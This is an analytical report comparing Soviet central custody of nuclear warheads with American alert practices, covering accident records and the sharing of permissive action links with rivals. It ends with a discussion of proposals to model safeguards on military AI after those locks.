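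A navigator at an air base near Khabarovsk, in the Far East, said that at 7 a.m. Moscow time, crews from the Twelfth Main Directorate loaded nuclear weapons onto his regiment's Su-24M strike aircraft, which he had never known them to do before. By his account, each aircrew received one envelope with codes for arming the weapons and another with its target, and after an hour the regiment's readiness dropped to four hours' notice.

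The story should be treated with caution because it rests on one man whom Sokov does not name. If it is true, the custodians who had refused General Kulikov his four warheads in 1975 now handed over weapons on the orders of a government that had just arrested the president. They would have broken no rule, because the order came from above through military channels, and they had no way of judging whether the people at the top had a right to give it. The crews would also have had the codes in envelopes, so the locks on the bombs would have offered little protection.

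The air force commander, Yevgeni Shaposhnikov, openly refused to follow the Emergency Committee, yet the alert order reached one of his regiments. Sokov concludes that the plotters did not need the service commanders. He thinks they raised the alert to warn the West against interfering. He considers the alert very dangerous because the military might have misread an American move as a provocation.

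### Control from the top

In August 1991, central control worked well against subordinates and anyone acting alone. There is no sign that any unit tried to use its nuclear weapons for or against the coup. Varennikov commanded the Ground Forces, but his missile brigades could get warheads only if the custodians released them. Yanaev's claim to be president gave him no power over the arsenal. Cutting a cable to Crimea did not set off Perimeter, because the system also needed a preliminary command and signs of nuclear explosions.

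Central control did not protect against the small group who ran the system. Sokov estimated that three men could take control from the president. The head of the KGB could isolate him, and the defence minister and the Chief of the General Staff could then take over the nuclear forces. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky told the Los Angeles Times that people usually worry about a stolen bomb or a mad battery commander, but that the coup had shown a loss of control at the top. If the leaders become desperate, he said, "there are no safeguards in any country". Blair made a similar point about the United States, where the military also had all the codes it needed to order a full attack.

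Service commanders who doubted that the coup would succeed gave some protection, but no one designing a command system could have counted on their doubt. They might have obeyed the Emergency Committee if it had looked more likely to win.

The reforms that followed dealt mainly with the leaders' bodyguards and communications. Gorbachev and then Yeltsin took these away from the KGB and gave them to separate agencies, so that one official could no longer isolate a president. As far as Sokov and Tsypkin know, the system for launching the missiles stayed the same. The Russian nuclear expert Alexei Arbatov later proposed giving the Chief of the General Staff's briefcase to the prime minister, who is supposed to be second in command but has no means of exercising that role. The government did not take up the idea.

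## Why the two systems differed and what each cost

Writers usually explain Soviet central custody by the party's fear of its own army. The KGB watched the army for the party, but the head of the KGB joined the August 1991 coup plot. Writers also cite the technology of early weapons, the kind of war Moscow expected, and geography and alliances. These explanations lead to different predictions about which warheads should have stayed in storage. Narang observes that a state may control different parts of its nuclear force in different ways, and Soviet practice varied enough between the services to test these predictions.

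### The party and its generals

The Communist Party had taken power by force, and the army was best able to take it away. The Party therefore had reason to give the warheads to a separate service, place informers throughout the forces and keep the codes in Moscow. Distrust of the army explains some things that military efficiency does not, such as why district commanders knew so little about the stores in their districts. It could also explain why the separation continued after the technical need for it had gone.

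The timing of the 1958 handover does not fit well with the idea that central custody was meant to protect the party from the military. In October 1957 Khrushchev dismissed the defence minister, Marshal Zhukov, whom the party accused of weakening its control over the armed forces. Within a year the leadership had moved the warheads from an industrial ministry to the defence ministry. Perhaps it thought the ministry was safe with Zhukov gone. But from then on the soldiers who guarded the warheads served under the same minister as those who would use them, so the arrangement protected the high command from its subordinates much better than it protected the party from the high command.

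Naval captains also had nuclear torpedoes from the late 1950s, and missile crews had armed intercontinental missiles from the second half of the 1960s, probably before electronic blocking could prevent an unauthorized launch. Leaders who mainly feared their officers would have handed over these weapons last. They might still have feared giving warheads to the land forces, because an artillery shell might be of some use in a civil war, while an intercontinental missile is of little use in a coup. That would explain the treatment of the land forces fairly well, but no available document shows a Soviet leader reasoning this way.

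Americans distrusted generals too. According to a 1948 article by Byron Miller, which the Department of Defense quotes, some supporters of civilian control of atomic energy feared "brass hat" abuse, and others thought that men with an authoritarian training would not respond adequately to the public will. Congress rejected a proposal to let serving officers sit on the Atomic Energy Commission's governing board. The supporters of civilian custody won at first, but the crises over Greece and Berlin, the first Soviet bomb and the Korean War strengthened the military's case. Soviet generals may have made similar arguments, but they had no equivalent of Congress to appeal to. The armed forces' ability to get the decision reversed may therefore have mattered more than distrust, which existed in both countries.

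### Weapons that needed specialists

Storing warheads separately added almost no delay to a Soviet launch while bombs needed specialist assembly and missiles took hours to prepare. Once silo missiles could be kept ready to launch, the Soviet Union mounted warheads on them. Of the four explanations, technology best predicts when this change came.

In *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, Hines (1995) concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials that the defence industry had more say than the General Staff over which weapons the country built. If so, the missile designers may in effect have settled the custody question, perhaps without anyone intending to change the policy, by supplying a missile for which separate warhead storage made no sense.

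But the United States started with the same technical problem and solved it fairly quickly. In 1948 Norris Bradbury, director of the Los Alamos laboratory, argued that the bombs needed constant inspection, testing and maintenance by people who could also see how to improve them. He thought the military could not learn to do this. The commission's scientific advisers agreed that there were valid technical reasons to keep the stockpile in civilian hands for the time being, and the commission planned to reopen the issue the next year. By mid-April, officials had arranged for emergency transfers and sped up the training of military technicians. In May Donald Carpenter, the civilian who now chaired the committee linking the services with the commission, decided that the military could already do everything except the inspections that led to better designs. He proposed giving the services custody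 and letting the commission's staff visit.

The Soviet forces could have trained their own crews in the same way. Later bombs needed no assembly, and by 1960 the Americans had shown that bombers could wait near a runway with bombs loaded. In 1990 Soviet bombers still had no bombs loaded, and most of the army's warheads were still in storage. Technology explains the change in the missile force well, but not why the other forces didn't change.

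### The expectation of a long crisis

Podvig argues that Soviet planners expected a nuclear war to come only after a prolonged crisis or conventional fighting, which would give them time to ready their forces. In his view, this expectation explains both why bombers did not fly patrols and why non-strategic weapons were stored separately. His explanation therefore covers the weapons that the technical explanation leaves out.

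This explanation also fits the handling of the army's warheads in the later decades. Hines, an American government analyst in the 1980s, writes that Soviet improvements in conventional operations were mainly meant to succeed in Europe without provoking a nuclear exchange. Issuing warheads to the missile brigades early in a war would have worked against that aim, because NATO might have noticed and fired first.

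American planners worried more than Soviet planners about an attack without warning. In 1989 Lippold judged that the United States had always been more inclined to plan for a "bolt-out-of-the-blue". Memories of surprise attack do not by themselves explain the difference, because the German attack of June 1941 did the Soviet Union far more damage than Pearl Harbor did the United States, yet American bombers were the ones on alert.

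The silo missiles are harder to reconcile with the expectation of a long crisis. According to Lippold, by the late 1980s more than 80 per cent of Soviet intercontinental missiles, carrying over 95 per cent of that force's warheads, could launch at short notice. A government confident of several days' warning did not need to keep so many missiles ready. Hines interviewed General Danilevich and other planners, and found that the military would have preferred to strike first but was deeply pessimistic about succeeding. It therefore prepared extensively both to launch on warning and to retaliate after an attack.

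Differences in the resources needed to keep weapons ready may explain part of this. A missile can wait in its silo for months with little attention, while a loaded bomber ties up an aircraft and its crew. Soviet planners could have thought a surprise attack unlikely and still have prepared for it where that took few resources. Podvig says only that the strategy "appears" to have relied on raising readiness in a crisis. Using that expectation to explain the forces' low peacetime readiness also risks circular reasoning, because the low readiness is part of the evidence for it.

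### Oceans and allies

The United States would have had to fight far from home. Its B-47 bomber could not reach the Soviet Union from American soil, so in 1950 and 1951 the air force established bases in England and French Morocco, according to the Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981). A bomb stored in New Mexico would have had to cross an ocean after war began. The United States had also promised to defend Western Europe, and its allies wanted to see the means of doing so. The Soviet Union could send warheads towards the likely front by rail, and it did not want to reassure its allies by giving them a part in nuclear decisions.

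This is a good explanation of where the two countries put their warheads, but a much weaker one of who held them. Soviet warheads in Cuba were across an ocean and close to the enemy, yet custodians still held them, as they did the warheads that Moscow later stored in Eastern Europe. The need for overseas bases also doesn't explain why the United States kept missiles and bombers on alert at home.

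Alliances have had a lasting effect, however. According to Podvig and Serrat, the United States keeps bombs at NATO air bases in underground vaults inside the aircraft shelters, with up to four in each vault, and does not load them onto aircraft in peacetime. The American air force says that dispersing the bombs and keeping them with the aircraft improves safety and security as well as availability. Podvig and Serrat estimated in 2017 that about 300 more non-strategic weapons were in New Mexico, at a site they compare to one of Russia's national-level stores. The United States therefore used something like the Soviet arrangement at home while keeping bombs beside the aircraft in Europe, which suggests that the alliance, more than a general preference for readiness, kept those bombs forward.

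Technology and strategy together explain most of the variation within the Soviet forces. Soviet leaders seem to have left warheads with the custodians unless doing so would have made the launcher lose most of its value. A silo missile would have lost nearly all its ability to launch quickly, and a submarine on patrol would have had no nuclear weapon at all. A bomber regiment or missile brigade that expected some days' notice would have lost much less.

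Why separation was normal in the Soviet Union but the exception in the United States after the 1950s is harder to explain. Distrust probably contributed, and so did a large organisation whose whole purpose was to run the warhead stores. No available document records why the Soviet leadership let missile crews hold armed missiles in the 1960s. If a document showed that party leaders refused to allow this until the designers promised them electronic blocking, distrust would deserve more weight than this report gives it.

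### Accidents on each side

The clearest harm from American readiness came from accidents. In January 1966 a B-52 on airborne alert collided with its refuelling tanker above the Spanish village of Palomares, and one of its bombs fell into the Mediterranean and was eventually recovered. *The Perils of Chrome Dome*, an Air & Space Forces Magazine article titled after the code name for the alert flights, reports that more than 1,600 air force personnel worked on the Palomares clean-up. In January 1968 another B-52 crashed on the ice near Thule air base in Greenland, and its four bombs broke up and scattered radioactive debris.

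Senior defence officials had been trying for several years to end these flights, according to Unredacted (2013), the National Security Archive's blog. The crash at Thule gave them the opportunity to do so. The flights had also damaged the alliances that readiness was partly meant to serve. After Palomares, Spain refused to let nuclear-armed aircraft fly over its territory again, and after Thule, Denmark insisted that the Americans consult it before any such flight over Greenland.

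Strategic Air Command kept a B-52 above the early-warning radar at Thule at all times so that the crew could report an attack that disabled the station. This was a sensible precaution against surprise, but the crew did not need to carry hydrogen bombs to do it.

The Pentagon's official list of accidents, which the Center for Defense Information reprinted with comments, has 32 entries from 1950 to 1980. The Pentagon wrote that none caused even a partial nuclear explosion, and that only Palomares and Thule spread nuclear material widely. It said airborne alert ended in 1968 because of the accidents, the rising cost, and the arrival of missiles that could respond quickly and survive an attack.

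A form of separation prevented worse accidents in the early years. The first twelve accidents listed run to February 1958, and in eleven of them no bomb had its nuclear capsule inside, so only the ordinary explosives could go off. Later designs sealed the nuclear material inside, which saved time but removed this protection. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety Issues, 1957-1986* (2014) describes how a B-52 carrying two multi-megaton bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in early 1961. Both bombs were in the "safe" position, but the force of the crash still set off mechanical actions in them, and one came closer to detonating than the other.

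Soviet bombers had no accidents of this kind because they hardly ever carried nuclear weapons. Podvig believes the bombers took off with them only for nuclear tests. He knows of one case of an aircraft landing with its bomb still aboard, after the crew had abandoned a test, and thinks it may be the only one.

The known Soviet accidents happened mostly in the forces that had taken their warheads out of storage. Two armed UR-100 missiles exploded in their silos in 1967, soon after the type entered service. According to an official account, nothing similar happened again, which Podvig partly credits to careful procedures. Crews fitted the warhead only after the missile was in its silo and fueled, so they never had to lower or fuel an armed missile.

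The navy did much worse. It lost three submarines at sea with 25 nuclear weapons aboard. In September 1977 a crew in Kamchatka damaged the fuel tanks of a nuclear-armed missile while loading it onto a submarine, and the missile caught fire and exploded. The navy recovered the warhead undamaged from the water. Submarines also caught fire in port many times, though it is not always clear whether they had weapons aboard. The submarine *Ekaterinburg*, which burned in dry dock in December 2011, may have been carrying 16 missiles with 64 warheads.

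Podvig knows of no accident involving Soviet non-strategic weapons, though he allows that some incidents may have gone unreported. If any of the 25 weapons lost at sea was a torpedo, he must mean only weapons on land. The record is still remarkable, because crews were always moving large numbers of warheads between stores. Most went by rail, under a branch of the military that gave priority to safety. As the Soviet Union was collapsing, thousands came back from Eastern Europe and the other republics, apparently without an accident.

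### What the counts leave out

A count of 32 American accidents against half a dozen Soviet ones does not show that central custody was several times safer, because even the American number is unreliable. *How Many Broken Arrows?* (Maggelet and Oskins, 2014) reports that the Pentagon listed 17 accidents in 1968, 27 by 1977 and 32 in 1980. ("Broken arrow" is military slang for a nuclear weapons accident.) Maggelet and Oskins, both retired air force nuclear weapons technicians, point out that the list still leaves out four failed launches of Thor missiles at Johnston Island, in the Pacific, in 1962. The Pentagon had told the press about at least two of them at the time.

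The list also changed because officials applied a new definition to old events. In January 1966 a warhead came off a missile aboard an American frigate, fell about eight feet and was dented. Officials called this an accident in the 1968 list, but only a "significant incident" by 1981. The Pentagon says in its introduction that aircraft never carry nuclear weapons on training flights, yet the third entry describes a B-50 that crashed in Ohio in 1950 on a training mission with a bomb aboard. Perhaps the introduction describes later practice. Eric Schlosser argues that the list contains inaccuracies and omits key events (*Interview with Eric Schlosser*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023).

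The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* gives a much larger figure, citing a 1970s study that found at least 1,200 American weapons were involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968. That study counted weapons rather than events and presumably included many minor mishaps, so the figure does not show that the Pentagon hid more than a thousand accidents.

The Soviet Union published no list of its nuclear weapons accidents. Its lost submarines and exploding missiles are known partly because they were too large to hide for ever. A lorry could overturn inside a closed military town without anyone outside hearing of it, whereas the crash of an American bomber on a Spanish village was reported around the world. The Soviet count is therefore probably further below the truth than the American one, though nobody can say by how much.

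The two sides also exposed their weapons to very different risks. Strategic Air Command flew more than 6,000 airborne alert missions before early 1961, according to the same Chrome Dome article as it appeared in Air Force Magazine (2011). If it then kept a dozen bombers in the air until the Thule accident, on flights of about 24 hours, it would have flown some 31,000 more. The accidents at Palomares and Thule would then amount to one serious spread of radioactive material for every 18,000 flights or so. That is a low risk for a single flight, but at 12 flights a day it means such an accident about every four years. The true number of flights was probably lower, which would make the risk per flight higher. No comparable Soviet rate exists, because the Soviet Union flew no such missions.

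The size of the forces also mattered. In the 1950s the United States had far more weapons than the Soviet Union, and many of its accidents involved early bombs on aircraft that had left service by 1981. A count of accidents over the whole Cold War therefore mixes the effects of custody with those of having more weapons earlier.

### Custody and alert rates

Custody determines who can get at a weapon. The alert rate affects how often people load it, fuel its missile or fly it, which is when accidents tend to happen. Tight custody and a low alert rate often went together, but not always. The allied fighter-bombers in Germany stood on 15 minutes' alert with bombs that were legally in American custody, while many other American weapons belonged to the armed forces but were kept in storage.

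In July 1956 a B-47 with no weapons aboard ran off the runway at Lakenheath, in eastern England, and crashed into a storage building that held three nuclear bombs. The bombs were in danger because they were kept close to a runway. None was on alert, and separate custodians could not have stopped the aircraft. A Soviet-style store several kilometres from the airfield would have avoided the danger.

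None of the first twelve accidents on the Pentagon's list happened on an airborne alert flight, and only one involved a bomber practising for ground alert. Most of the others happened while crews were moving weapons by air, rehearsing attacks or deploying overseas. Custody probably did matter here, because an air force that has its own bombs can take them on such flights whenever it likes, while Soviet air commanders would have needed the custodians to release a bomb first.

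The end of airborne alert in 1968 is the closest thing to an experiment on the effect of alert flights, because the air force stopped flying them but kept its bombs and its ground alert. Air & Space Forces Magazine counts 25 accidents involving air force aircraft from 1950 to the Thule crash. If all 25 are on the Pentagon's list of 32, only seven entries remain for the missiles, the navy and the twelve years after Thule. Ending the flights therefore seems to have removed much of the danger without any change in custody, though safer weapon designs must also have helped.

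Submarines are a useful check because crews on both sides held the warheads. Lippold puts about half of the American missile submarines on alert, compared with 30 to 40 per cent of the Soviet ones, only 20 per cent of which were on station. The United States lost none of its missile submarines. Custody determined only whether submarines that sank had warheads aboard. Neither custody nor alert rates can explain why the Soviet navy did worse at sea. The condition of its boats and the training of its crews are more likely reasons.

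### What each system protected against

The table compares the two systems as they were in the early 1960s, before most of the locks.

| Danger | Soviet warheads in central custody | American weapons on alert with the forces |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue use | Strong protection against unit commanders, who had no warheads; weak against those who commanded the custodians | Moderate protection, from discipline and the rule that no one person may have access to a weapon alone |
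| Accident | Strong on land, because most warheads stayed in store | Weaker, because crews often loaded and flew with weapons |
| Surprise attack | Weak, because the enemy could destroy a store or block its exits | Strong, because bombers could take off within the warning time |
| Loss of leadership | Weak, because custodians might never receive the order to release warheads | Strong, because some commanders could act without the president |

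The strong protection in the last American entry came from predelegation, at the expense of the president's control.

Soviet silo missiles were an exception to both systems. Once they had central blocking, they were strongly protected against rogue crews and far better protected against surprise attack than warheads kept in storage, but launching them depended on a signal from Moscow.

The weaknesses of the two systems also became visible at different times. American bombers crashed in peacetime, sometimes on other countries' territory, and journalists and foreign governments asked questions about the crashes. The main Soviet weakness, slowness under attack, would have shown fully only in a war. The army's failed exercises hinted at it but did not force the leadership to reconsider the system.

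## American disclosure of nuclear locks to rivals

The United States had an interest in good locks on Soviet weapons because a Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders would have killed Americans. Between 1961 and 1963, it let the Soviet Union know about PALs, which American laboratories were still developing. Harold Agnew, the scientist who had told the sentry in Germany to shoot the bomb, later directed Los Alamos and wanted to go much further. "Anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this," he said, giving India, Pakistan, China and Iran as examples.

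American governments did not follow that advice consistently. According to *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024), they shared safety and security technology with Britain, France, the Soviet Union and later Russia, but withheld important techniques from China and Pakistan.

### Articles, a speech and two meetings

Soviet officials could have learned of the locks from the American press. In the spring of 1961 Sandia, the laboratory that engineered the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, presented a prototype to Congress, and articles about the locks appeared in the press during the same period. People were already arguing publicly about safeguards in general. Goldstein and Miller wrote in *Accidental War* in 1962 that the subject had no experts, only students who read the newspapers and the reports of RAND, a research institute. Some of these students trusted the armed services' "fail safe"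 techniques, while others pointed to 50 known weapons failures.

Kennedy's order to fit PALs in Europe was very recent. The Executive Office of the President's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) includes a memorandum of 22 May 1962 that gave him several options. It also includes a crash programme that his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, outlined in early June.

In December 1962, two months after the Cuban crisis, John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the locks in a very public speech in Ann Arbor, Michigan. *Regional Arms Control Agreements and the Economics of Disarmament* (Humphrey, 1962), a senator's address, evidently closed the same symposium. Most American weapons did not yet have a PAL, so McNaughton was telling the Soviet Union more about a plan and its purpose than about a working system.

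Americans also discussed the locks with Soviets in private. The subject came up at the 1963 Pugwash conference, one of a series of unofficial meetings between scientists from both blocs, and at a meeting in Chicago that the Soviet officer V. F. Tolubko attended. In 1972 Tolubko took command of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which controlled the Soviet land-based missiles.

### Did the Soviet Union take up the idea?

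Tolubko's attendance is the best evidence that the American message reached someone influential. He later published an article that writers cite as a sign of Soviet interest, and Western witnesses credit the disclosures with helping to bring about Soviet locks. Neither the article nor the testimony is strong evidence that the disclosures had this effect. Tolubko could have learned about locks from Soviet designers by the time he wrote. The Western witnesses knew what Americans had told the Soviet side, but they were not present when Soviet officials decided what to build.

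The Soviet Union also had its own reasons to want such controls. Kramer stresses the Cuban missile crisis, and another reason was that Soviet silo missiles were kept with their warheads fitted.

The Soviet equipment also does not look like a copy. Soviet engineers started with strategic missiles, but if they had been following the American example closely, they would probably have started with tactical weapons.

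That is evidence against copying, but weaker evidence against influence. The Americans had passed on the idea that a weapon can be built to stay locked until higher command sends a code, and a country that adopted the idea would still have designed equipment to suit its own forces. The disclosures may have drawn attention to technical locks sooner, or helped people in Moscow who already wanted them. The Soviet Union would probably have built some form of blocking anyway. A Soviet design paper that cited the American locks would greatly strengthen the case for influence, but no such paper is available.

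Some accounts also say the United States offered its lock technology to the Soviet Union in 1971, but the claim is poorly documented. If it is true, officials in Washington evidently did not think the earlier disclosures had been enough.

### Concepts and know-how

Most explanations of why states withhold safeguards are based on the donor's motives. Providing help might look like approval of another country's nuclear weapons and so encourage more states to build them, and it can be politically damaging. Ding argues that the technology matters too, because even a willing government finds some safeguards much harder to share than others.

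A country can share a basic device with another by explaining the idea, but sharing a complex one requires tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire by doing the work and cannot fully write down. Engineers have to pass it on in person without giving away secrets about their own warheads. In Ding's theory, this takes trust, which the engineers build by working together over time.

The first permissive action links (PALs) were combination locks, and a competent engineer who hears that such a lock exists can design another. These early locks were also fairly easy to defeat. Steven Bellovin's *Permissive Action Links*, a computer scientist's survey of the public record, describes how designers disguised the appearance and markings of an early switch so that nobody could tell what it did without the weapon's manual.

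In 1961 scientists at the Livermore laboratory began work on a different approach, a weapon that would become unusable if anyone tampered with its lock. By 1964 they had shown that this would work. Some later weapons have a protective skin around the lock or the whole weapon, and piercing it does irreparable damage. Later PALs also accept several kinds of code. One transmission can unlock a chosen group of weapons, and other codes are for training or for disabling a weapon.

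Protection against accidents became more complex as well. In one American design, barriers isolate the parts that detonate the warhead, and electrical power can reach them only through two switches called strong links. One closes when the operator enters a code. The other closes when sensors detect the right kind of flight, such as the acceleration of a missile followed by free fall. A fire or crash should close either link less than once in a thousand times. If the two fail independently, the chance that both close is less than one in a million:

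1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

The calculation is easy to share, but making sure that the links fail independently is much harder, because one fire could affect both links. An engineer has to know how the casing, wiring and explosives behave together, and cannot explain much of that without describing the warhead.

The newer locks depended less on secrecy than the old ones. According to a 1987 assessment that Bellovin quotes, even someone with the weapon, a set of drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not set it off without the code. If so, telling a rival how the lock worked would have done little to help it use a stolen American bomb, and the danger was that it would learn how to build a better bomb of its own.

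### Russia, China and Pakistan

American and Russian weapons scientists began working together soon after the Soviet Union broke up. The directors of their laboratories exchanged visits in 1992, and the scientists then ran joint experiments in basic physics. By December 1994, when the two governments agreed to exchange information on warhead safety and security, many of the people involved already knew one another. They could discuss how explosives behave in an accident, how to protect warheads from fire and lightning, and how to estimate such risks. Both sides held back classified information, including their warhead designs.

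Ding, who follows this exchange up to 2007, counts it as a successful transfer of complex technology. Work on harmless subjects came before work on sensitive ones, which supports the theory. But Russia had about as much experience designing warheads as the United States, so a careless remark by an American engineer would have taught the Russians fairly little.

China asked for information on PALs in the early 1990s, but the Clinton administration refused because it thought the answer would reveal too much about American weapon design. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that the two countries cooperated on nuclear science, nuclear power, and civil nuclear safety and security after the political opening of the early 1970s. Hecker, who was director of Los Alamos when China made its request, describes the country as a latecomer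 to all these fields and "eager to learn". Since China was still learning about nuclear safety, it probably had much to learn about warheads too.

In the mid-1990s, American and Chinese laboratories started a programme on guarding and accounting for nuclear material. It ended late in the decade, amid American accusations that China had stolen warhead secrets. After that, any president would have found it hard to defend sharing locks with China. But the United States refused to share them before the worst of the scandal, so domestic politics cannot fully explain the refusal.

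Later contacts between the United States and China focused on other dangers. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford University programme that ran from 2014 to 2020, with nuclear and radiological terrorism among its main subjects. In 2016 the two countries jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing. Experts from both sides met there in July 2026, but NTI (2026), an American non-profit that helped host the meeting, says that strategic competition has derailed official engagement.

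Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration debated whether to give it PALs, largely out of concern about terrorists. Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007) quotes a New York Times report that the administration decided it could not, citing legal restrictions. These probably included the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which does not recognise Pakistan as a nuclear-weapon state and forbids the United States to help any country without that status make nuclear weapons.

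The administration paid for other kinds of protection instead. Sanger and Broad (2007), in *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms*, report that the secret programme cost almost $100 million over six years. It supplied helicopters, night-vision equipment and nuclear detectors, and trained Pakistani personnel in the United States. A training centre in Pakistan was due to open in 2007 but was far from complete. Lewis (2010), in *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile*, calculates that the programme made up about one per cent of American aid to Pakistan over the period, which implies total aid of around $10 billion.

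Hot Air (2007), a political blog, quotes the same newspaper report, in which officials say that the United States had in the past "shared ideas — but not technologies". With France in the early 1970s, it used a method called negative guidance. French scientists described their work on locks, and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track. This let the Americans help while volunteering very little.

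The table sets Ding's four cases beside other explanations that fit them.

| Case | Technology | Result | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Basic | Shared | Fear of accidental war |
| China, 1990–99 | Complex | Withheld | China could have learned a lot about warheads |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld | Legal limits and Pakistani suspicion |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared | Russia had little to learn about warheads |

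Four cases are too few to separate these explanations. France is a useful additional case because it was an ally with much to learn about warheads, and the United States still found a way to help. That fits Ding's emphasis on trust, but also the simpler view that governments help their friends. The theory seems strongest on how sharing happens once a government is willing. It explains less convincingly why the United States refused Pakistan, where the law might have prevented a transfer even between engineers who fully trusted each other. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a similar lesson from the PAL case, that earlier contact between specialists can be critical to later cooperation.

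### Can a lock make a rival less safe?

Feaver raised a more basic objection in the early 1990s, when American specialists were discussing help for new nuclear states. A government that cannot lock its weapons has a good reason to keep them in pieces, under guard and away from the troops. Given locks, it may feel safe enough to assemble the weapons, mate them with missiles and put them on alert. More weapons would then be ready to fire, even though each would be harder to misuse.

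A hypothetical example shows how the two effects could balance. Suppose a state keeps ten assembled weapons, and locks cut each weapon's yearly chance of unauthorised use by nine tenths. The total risk of unauthorised use would stay below its original level until the state had 100 assembled weapons. This calculation overstates the benefit of locks because it omits dangers they do not prevent. A locked warhead can still burn on a lorry and scatter plutonium, and an enemy who sees missiles with warheads attached may be tempted to strike first.

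The history of the two superpowers only weakly supports the objection. Locks made the American services more willing to disperse weapons in a crisis, but both countries seem to have made many weapons ready before they had locks for them. Wanting weapons ready apparently mattered more than having locks.

Feaver's worry may apply better to a small nuclear state than to either superpower. Such a state might keep its warheads apart from its missiles mainly because it has no other way to control them, and even a few missiles with warheads attached could greatly change a regional crisis.

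One reply is that separate storage has its own dangers. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that Pakistan's practice of keeping warheads apart from their triggers and delivery vehicles leaves the parts most exposed, because people are constantly moving and reassembling them. Most of the country's nuclear facilities are in or near areas where the Pakistani Taliban and al-Qaeda were present. The practice was mainly meant to stop a confrontation with India from escalating too quickly, so a measure that reduces one danger may increase another.

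Separation also tends to end when the danger is greatest. A state that fears an attack will probably assemble its weapons whether or not it has locks, and officers may then have usable weapons just as communications begin to fail. A lock would be most useful then. This seems a good argument for helping a state that already plans to disperse its weapons in a crisis, but a weaker one for helping a state that might not make such plans without the locks.

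Donors can also choose safeguards that do less to encourage readiness. Better fences, detectors and guards protect stored warheads without making it easier to keep them on missiles. Much of what the United States gave Pakistan was of this kind, though probably more because of the law than because of Feaver's objection.

### Hidden switches and lost secrets

Pakistan was wary of American locks. Agence France-Presse, summarising the New York Times report, says the Pakistanis suspected that American technology in their warheads could include a secret "kill switch" that would let the Americans turn the weapons off.

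The suspicion was reasonable, since some American PALs already accepted a code that disables the weapon. Pakistan would also have had trouble checking for a hidden function, because a lock that ruins the weapon when a thief tampers with it also keeps the owner from opening it to inspect it. American engineers could have supplied drawings or spare units for inspection, but Pakistan would still have had to trust that the installed units were the same.

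Fitting the locks would have exposed Pakistani secrets as well. A PAL deep inside a warhead has to work with the warhead's circuits, so the engineers who adapt the lock need to know a good deal about the warhead's design. Sanger and Broad report that Pakistan was reluctant to reveal critical details about its arsenal even for the more limited programme, and that Americans were debating whether this reluctance had made the programme less effective. Pakistan had little reason to tell the United States how its weapons worked or where they were if it feared that Americans might seize them.

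The Soviet Union faced neither problem in the early 1960s, because its engineers could take an idea from a speech and build the equipment themselves. Pakistan apparently did much the same, and by 2007 American officials believed it had developed its own version of the PAL. Pakistan could be sure that no American had put a switch in the device, but American officials had little way of knowing how well it would work.

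## What the comparison suggests about rivals and AI safeguards

American officials had little way of knowing how well Pakistan's home-made warhead locks would work, and they know even less about the AI safeguards of China and Russia. An AI safeguard is a technical or organisational measure that limits what a military AI system does, who can use it or when it acts. Many are software settings or internal rules, which satellites cannot photograph.

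Several Americans have proposed the nuclear lock as a model for AI safeguards. In May 2020 Jason Matheny, then a member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI". Congress had created the commission to advise on AI and defence. Ding takes the phrase from an interview, probably Matheny's with the podcast Eye on AI (2020).

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its 2021 final report, NSCAI recommended research on features that would stop unauthorised people from using an autonomous weapon or changing its key settings. It thought the United States might share some of these features with Russia and China, as it had shared PALs with the Soviet Union. But the commission was unsure whether AI had any equivalent of a PAL. A PAL adds nothing to a bomb's explosive power, whereas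 a measure that keeps an AI system from accidentally escalating a fight might also make the system much better at fighting.

The commission treated unauthorised use and accidental escalation as one problem. A PAL checks whether somebody has permission to use a weapon, and engineers can do much of that for software with passwords and encryption keys. Such checks may not prevent accidental escalation, because the person using the system may be fully authorised.

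RAND returned to the comparison in a January 2025 commentary, when Matheny was its president, so the idea has fewer independent supporters than it seems to. RAND argued that the United States might again want to make a competitor safer in its own interest, but warned that much safety work has other uses. A test of how well a model can help with cyberattacks could also be used to train it to do so, and research into the inner workings of models has in a few cases led to more efficient designs. RAND therefore thought it safer to discuss risk management and incident reporting than to cooperate on technology.

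The precedent is weaker than either body suggests. Both say that a technology was shared, and NSCAI dates the sharing to the 1970s, but the well-documented disclosures took place in the early 1960s and conveyed only an idea.

The longer history of the two arsenals may be more useful than the story of the PAL. It suggests that a rival who lacks one's own safeguard may have a different one, and that rulers adopt controls that protect their own authority but do not necessarily prevent accidents. It also suggests that controls loosen or change form when speed becomes valuable, and that fear of losing central command can make automation more attractive.

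### Safeguards an outsider might miss

An American who looked for coded locks on Soviet bombs in 1960 would have found none. An observer who overlooked the guarded stores where the bombs were kept might have concluded that the Soviet Union was careless with them.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was in a similar position in 2021, when it found "little evidence" that America's competitors had equally rigorous procedures for autonomous weapons. The United States had published Directive 3000.09, which requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development begins and again before it is fielded. Russia and China had published nothing comparable, and the commission wrote that their processes were secret, "if they exist at all".

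That wording leaves the question open, but elsewhere in the chapter the commission considers it likely that Russia and China will field systems with less testing. As evidence, it cites poorly performing robotic vehicles that Russia had sent to Syria and a drone that a Chinese company advertised as able to carry out lethal strikes by itself. An advertisement is poor evidence of how an army would use the drone or who would have to approve a strike.

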